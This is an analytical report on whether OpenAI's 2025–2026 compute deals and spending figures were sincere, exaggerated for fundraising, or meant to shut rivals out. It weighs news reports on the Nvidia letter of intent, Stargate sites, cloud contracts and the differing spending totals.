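Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that in September 2026 both companies were looking for data centers of only 20 to 30 megawatts to meet immediate demand while their gigawatt projects were under construction. One gigawatt would take 40 sites of 25 megawatts. Each site needs its own lease, staff and network connections, so companies planning campuses as large as OpenAI's would normally avoid such small sites.

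This is good evidence that OpenAI was short of capacity itself, since a company with idle machines would have used them first. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already said that the company had to make "hard decisions" about which models to train and which products to expand.

OpenAI and Anthropic may still have raised each other's rent by bidding for small sites. But buying up small sites is a poor way to shut out rivals, because many owners have one and a rival that loses one can look for another. A shortage in 2026 shows only that OpenAI hadn't bought too much for that year. Its orders for 2029 or 2030 could still exceed its needs.

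### Altman's warnings about double counting

Two months later, Altman warned suppliers not to expect too much from OpenAI. He reportedly told Samsung managers that the industry was counting some AI demand for memory twice (Dobler, 2026, *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*). At a Semafor event on November 16, he said many chipmakers were "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips".

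格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) gives more of Altman's explanation of why he thinks chipmakers are overestimating OpenAI's demand. He says the industry had essentially one supplier of AI chips for a long time, so anyone planning wafer production could ask companies like OpenAI how much they expected to need. Now there are several suppliers. If OpenAI needs 10 GW of chips and three designers each expect to sell it 6 GW, the designers will together ask factories to prepare for 18 GW.

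OpenAI's announced chip deals don't show double counting on that scale. Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW through 2030. Adding 6 GW from AMD and 10 GW from Broadcom gives 28 GW, close to the 30 GW OpenAI plans to have by then. The overcounting may come from orders that other chipmakers hope for, or from memory makers that count the same memory twice, once in OpenAI's letters and again in Nvidia's orders. If memory makers are double counting this way, OpenAI's letters helped create the problem Altman described.

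If Altman sincerely expected a surplus, he had little reason to hold capacity that OpenAI didn't need, because preemption fails once supply is plentiful. But his warning could also have served OpenAI's interests. Convincing Samsung that demand was weaker than it looked might get OpenAI a lower price. It might also persuade manufacturers to build fewer factories, which would keep supply scarce and protect companies that had already reserved theirs. That second motive would support the preemption explanation, but it conflicts with OpenAI's public request a year earlier that Samsung and SK Hynix expand production.

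The warning also fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI uses compute deals to raise money. Nvidia's shares had fallen almost 29% in a month, and doubts about future chip sales were unlikely to make investors more willing to back the suppliers that help finance OpenAI. However, Altman added that he expected demand for computing to keep growing in the long run.

Supply was not yet plentiful when he spoke. AMD said demand still exceeded supply, and Micron had committed more than 75% of its shipments for the 2027 financial year and could not say when supply and demand would balance. Because the shortages have not ended, nobody can yet observe what OpenAI will do with any excess capacity once they do.

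### A failed attempt or no attempt

Anthropic found capacity, so OpenAI did not shut it out. OpenAI could still have tried, but an attempt would probably have failed because Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, sell it their own chips and have far more cash than OpenAI.

OpenAI's choices are therefore better evidence of its intentions than Anthropic's supply of computing power. An observer might start with a 10% belief that holding back rivals was a major motive. Anthropic's getting plenty of capacity might be 70% likely if that was a major motive and 90% likely if it wasn't, which lowers the belief only to 8%. Letting the Abilene site go might be 20% likely with that motive and 50% likely without it, which lowers the belief further, to about 3%. These percentages are guesses, but the second event matters more as long as a company trying to hold back rivals would rarely give up a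 sought-after site.

A failed attempt to shut rivals out would have left different evidence, such as a supplier that refused OpenAI's request for exclusivity, or sites that OpenAI paid to hold and never used. Smaller developers would also be more likely to be shut out than Anthropic, because a startup without a cloud company among its shareholders can't take over generator orders worth $3.4 billion or promise Amazon $110 billion. But OpenAI would gain little from shutting out companies that take few of its customers, so any harm to them was more likely a side effect of its purchases than their purpose.

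## What became of the announced deals and spending figures

If OpenAI announced large deals mainly to raise money, many of them should have been dropped or scaled back once it had the money. The totals it gave in public should also have been higher than the ones it used in private. By late 2026, enough had happened to check both predictions roughly.

### Nvidia's letter of intent

The letter that OpenAI and Nvidia announced on September 22, 2025 was one of the most prominent of the deals, though among the least legally binding. It covered at least 10 GW, starting in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". Nvidia's shares rose about 4%. *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that analysts thought the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue,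 and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it the biggest AI infrastructure project in history.

Ten weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." OpenAI was still getting Nvidia's chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Kress added that Nvidia had left the planned agreement out of its forecast of about $500 billion in demand for its newest systems in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia had publicized the deal widely, so the omission suggests that its managers knew how tentative it was.

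At the start of February 2026, Huang told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment". He said that OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that much and that Nvidia would decide on each funding round separately (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the Financial Times, reported that a $30 billion investment would replace the larger plan. Nvidia made that investment as part of OpenAI's $110 billion round.

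The headline figure therefore overstated Nvidia's investment by $70 billion. But the smaller sum may have reached OpenAI sooner than it would have under the letter, whose terms worked out to about $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, OpenAI would have had to deploy 3 GW to receive $30 billion, and it had only 1.9 GW from all its suppliers in 2025.

The plan for the chips has held up better than the plan for the money. Nvidia now puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW through 2030, although some of that may be capacity OpenAI had arranged before the letter. Nvidia has also taken on a different kind of risk by guaranteeing part of the value of the Ohio campus. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia cut the guarantee from about $250 billion and limited it to a first phase of 4.25 GW. Nvidia could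 still lose up to $105 billion, a risk it probably would not have accepted if the project existed only on paper.

### Contracts, pauses and cancellations

Most of the other large announcements have survived in some form.

| Announcement | Position in late 2026 | Stated reason for any change |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas | Partly running, with more under construction | |
| Oracle, over $300 billion | Signed, with payments starting in 2027 | |
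| Microsoft, $250 billion | Signed | |
| Amazon, $38 billion | Signed, then extended by $100 billion in February 2026 | |
| AMD, 6 GW | First gigawatt signed and deliveries beginning | |
| Broadcom, 10 GW | First chip designed | |
| Ohio campus, about 8 GW | Lease signed, first 0.8 GW expected in 2028 | |
| Nvidia, 10 GW and up to $100 billion | Investment changed to $30 billion in February 2026 | Nvidia would invest "one step at a time" |
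| Samsung and SK Hynix, 900,000 wafers a month | No firm orders known | |
| Stargate UK | Paused in April 2026 | Regulation and energy costs |
| Expansion of the Abilene campus | Dropped in March 2026 | Financing and OpenAI's changing needs |

In September 2025, 6,400 people were working on the Abilene site, according to Fortune (2025). That month, OpenAI and its partners announced five more US sites, and Altman told reporters in Abilene that even the full set would not meet demand for ChatGPT. By August 2026, OpenAI had more than half a dozen sites under active development, including one in Wisconsin with Oracle, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. OpenAI had also stopped relying mainly on Stargate and was renting more capacity from cloud companies. Stargate's original $500 billion figure is hard to check because some of the capacity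 OpenAI first expected from the venture may now come under other contracts.

OpenAI launched Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale during President Trump's visit to Britain in September 2025, when companies pledged a total of £150 billion in investment. Seven months later, OpenAI paused the project and said it would resume when regulation and energy costs allowed, according to The Decoder. Electricity was already expensive in Britain at the time of the launch, so OpenAI could have foreseen at least part of the problem. Of all the announcements, this one looks most like a plan OpenAI publicized before deciding whether it made sense.

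The AMD deal, by contrast, has moved forward. In November 2026 a cloud company called TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity for six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). Chips that OpenAI obtains through other companies count toward AMD's warrant, so this contract could cover nearly half of the first gigawatt. OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker Cerebras also ties shares to purchases. Claw Times, a small site relaying CNBC's account of a Cerebras filing, reports that OpenAI has options on a further 1.25 gigawatts through 2030 and earns all of its Cerebras shares only if it buys 2 gigawatts.

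The purchase contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are all still in place, but OpenAI and its partners have changed or dropped most of their letters of intent and plans for single sites. One would expect this whatever OpenAI's motives were, because companies sign letters of intent when they are still unsure. A reader in autumn 2025 could have predicted fairly well which announcements would last from their legal form, without considering the amounts.

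Little of the announced capacity is known to be running. OpenAI's latest known total is the 1.9 GW it reported for 2025, about 6% of the 30 GW it wants by 2030. This is almost no evidence of whether the plans were sincere, because Nvidia and AMD had not scheduled any deliveries before the second half of 2026.

### Six totals that count different things

Reports of OpenAI's planned spending have ranged from $150 billion to $1.4 trillion.

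| Date | Total | Where it came from | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $150 billion | Projection for investors | Computing costs, 2025–2030 | $25 billion |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Altman, in public | Commitments for about 30 GW over eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Told to investors and soon public | Compute through 2030 | $120 billion |
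| March 31, 2026 | About $665 billion | Financial statements | Purchase commitments already made, mostly for compute | No single period |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Person who knew the projections | Compute through 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Presentation for a computing deal | Compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

The averages for the February and $750 billion figures are based on an assumed 2026 start. The $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion figures are fairly comparable because all three run to 2030. As Stan points out, the $856 billion figure may cover more kinds of spending because it includes infrastructure as well as compute.

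The $1.4 trillion looks like the total cost of building the computing capacity, including data centers that partners would pay for and OpenAI would rent. Fortune (2025) described it as the commitment behind 30 GW, which comes to $47 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the $50 billion that OpenAI's executives gave as the full cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity. The figure must also have included non-binding deals, because OpenAI's signed contracts came to much less.

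Many people took the $600 billion figure as a huge cut from $1.4 trillion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* set the two side by side. But OpenAI expects to spend much more at the end of the period than at the start, so stopping the count in 2030 removes a large share of the total. Tunguz added up the announced deals, got $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035, and spread it over the years with a model that is admittedly a guess. The model has OpenAI spending $173 billion in 2029 and $295 billion in 2030. Working backward from its growth rates gives about $112 billion in 2028 and $50 billion in 2027:

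50 + 112 + 173 + 295 = $630 billion

Adding a smaller sum for 2026 would bring the total to perhaps $650 billion by the end of 2030, even if OpenAI carried out every deal on Tunguz's list. That is only a little more than $600 billion, so the February figure may have been a small cut or no cut at all.

The $600 billion projection probably includes the contracts OpenAI had already signed with cloud and hardware companies, although Capacity, a trade publication, says it excludes them. According to OODA Loop, The Wall Street Journal attributed the later rise to $750 billion to new agreements with cloud companies, and these would not have raised the projection if it excluded contracts.

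The $665 billion comes from OpenAI's financial statements, which The Information reviewed and Dina summarized. It counts purchases that OpenAI had already agreed to make, some of them due after 2030. If OpenAI pays in even installments, about $60 billion of the Oracle contract and $50 billion of the Amazon contracts would come due after that year. That would leave at most $555 billion due through 2030, about nine-tenths of the $600 billion plan. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI may therefore have been legally committed to most of what it had told investors it would spend.

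### Comparing public and private figures

The total in OpenAI's private July 2026 presentation was 43% higher than the one it had given publicly in February. If OpenAI had been exaggerating in public, the public figure would have been the higher one.

However, the two figures are five months apart, and OpenAI kept signing deals in between. If the Journal's account is right, new cloud agreements explain $150 billion of the $256 billion difference. A broader definition could explain much of the rest. The figures count against the idea that OpenAI was exaggerating its plans in February, but they don't show that it was understating them.

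Even that conclusion needs some care, because the July presentation was confidential but may still have been a sales pitch. OpenAI prepared it for a computing deal, and a supplier deciding whether to build for OpenAI would like to see large future orders. It also projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, compared with about $36 billion in 2026. Financial statements are better evidence, and they too showed commitments above the public $600 billion, though partly because they cover later years.

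By February, announcing a smaller spending figure may also have been the better way to raise money. ITdaily's *Nvidia won't invest $100 billion in OpenAI after all* described investors as growing more cautious, and *OpenAI's Staggering Financial Blueprint*, from the newsletter Think Intelligence, presented the revised plan as tying spending more closely to expected revenue. The yearly average was $175 billion in November's public figure, $120 billion in February's, and $171 billion in July's private one, which fits the version of the fundraising theory in which public totals follow investors' mood.

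But if Tunguz's model is roughly right, the average dips mostly because it leaves out the expensive later years, and OpenAI's plans grew between February and July because it signed more contracts. I find this more likely, since it relies on reported agreements rather than a hidden plan. An internal budget from February 2026 would show which explanation is right. If it showed $850 billion, that would mean OpenAI had been telling investors what they wanted to hear.

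The comparison for autumn 2025 gives the opposite result. In September OpenAI projected just over $150 billion of computing costs through 2030, according to Fortune (2025), and two months later Altman was talking about $1.4 trillion. This gap is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks, because the $150 billion can't have included the full Oracle contract, which at $60 billion a year from 2027 comes to $240 billion by the end of 2030. OpenAI either counted only some of its computing costs in September or greatly expanded its plans within weeks. Either way, the September projection is a poor guide to what its leaders privately expected in November.

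### How much OpenAI has to pay

OpenAI's announcements are costly signals only to the extent that it has to pay. PitchBook, a research firm that covers private companies, overstated how fixed OpenAI's obligations are in a 2026 analyst note on its planned listing. It put them at over $1.15 trillion and said that they "do not flex downward". Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for $588 billion of Tunguz's identical total. Most of the rest comes from deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and in 2025 the only binding purchase in those three deals was AMD's first gigawatt.

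Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* explains that an AI company usually starts paying when the supplier delivers the capacity, and that a gigawatt-scale data center can take 24 to 36 months to build. Much of the cost of contracts signed in 2025 and 2026 will therefore come due in 2027 and 2028. Until then, OpenAI can show investors the contracts without having paid for much of the capacity. If it sold shares to the public then, its current owners could benefit from the contracts before anyone knew whether OpenAI could pay for them.

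OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has apparently treated the commitments as a real burden, which she would have little reason to do if the company could drop the deals at no cost. She had been telling associates since October 2025 that she favored a listing in 2027, and by spring she was citing the size of the commitments as a reason to wait, according to PitchBook. The Journal also described cloud spending as a source of tension between her and Altman.

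Anthropic's filing gives some idea of how much of its commitments a company like OpenAI might be able to escape. The investment firm AdValorem reports in *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) that about $213.8 billion (24%) of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet or comes with a right to terminate. Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion (31%) to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver, as Sean notes.

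OpenAI's terms could be quite different. But if the same shares applied to its $665 billion, it could not get out of paying between $205 billion and $505 billion. Even the lower figure is about four years of revenue at the rate OpenAI reached in November 2026. By this measure its contracts are costly commitments, even if suppliers would have trouble collecting from a bankrupt company.

Anthropic's filing also gives a reason to be cautious about spending totals reported in the press. An earlier report put the company's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years, but the first version of the filing gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven. Zinner cautions that the two figures may cover different agreements. If they cover the same one, the binding part was a little over half of the reported amount, and some of the totals reported for OpenAI could also overstate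 what it is bound to spend.

### How much fundraising explains

Critics make three claims about OpenAI's announcements, and the mildest, that OpenAI used them to help raise money, is well supported. Some of the suppliers it had announced deals with later invested. The clearest case is Nvidia, which never completed the investment it had announced but put $30 billion into OpenAI's largest funding round five months after the announcement.

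OpenAI did exaggerate in autumn 2025. OpenAI and Nvidia publicized an investment more than three times as large as the one Nvidia made, and Altman treated letters of intent and options much like contracts in his $1.4 trillion figure. The Nvidia headline gave the wrong impression, even though the two companies had correctly labeled the agreement a letter of intent.

Signs of exaggeration are much rarer in 2026. In July, the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a 3.2 GW campus called Camellia, priced at $20 billion. That can't include the chips, which would bring the total to around $160 billion. A company that wanted to announce the largest possible figure would have used the higher number. OpenAI also listed its capital spending and dependence on computing power as risks when it described its business to investors that spring, according to a news report reposted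 by Newsfilter.

OpenAI's later contracts are evidence against the strongest claim about fundraising, that OpenAI would not have made the deals if they didn't help it raise money. After announcing $110 billion of funding in February 2026, it could have scaled back its plans. Instead, it signed enough new cloud contracts to raise its projected spending by a quarter, even though investors were nervous and its own finance chief had doubts. The public learned of the higher projection from the Journal's unnamed source, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have been using that number for publicity. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares and still had a reason to impress investors.
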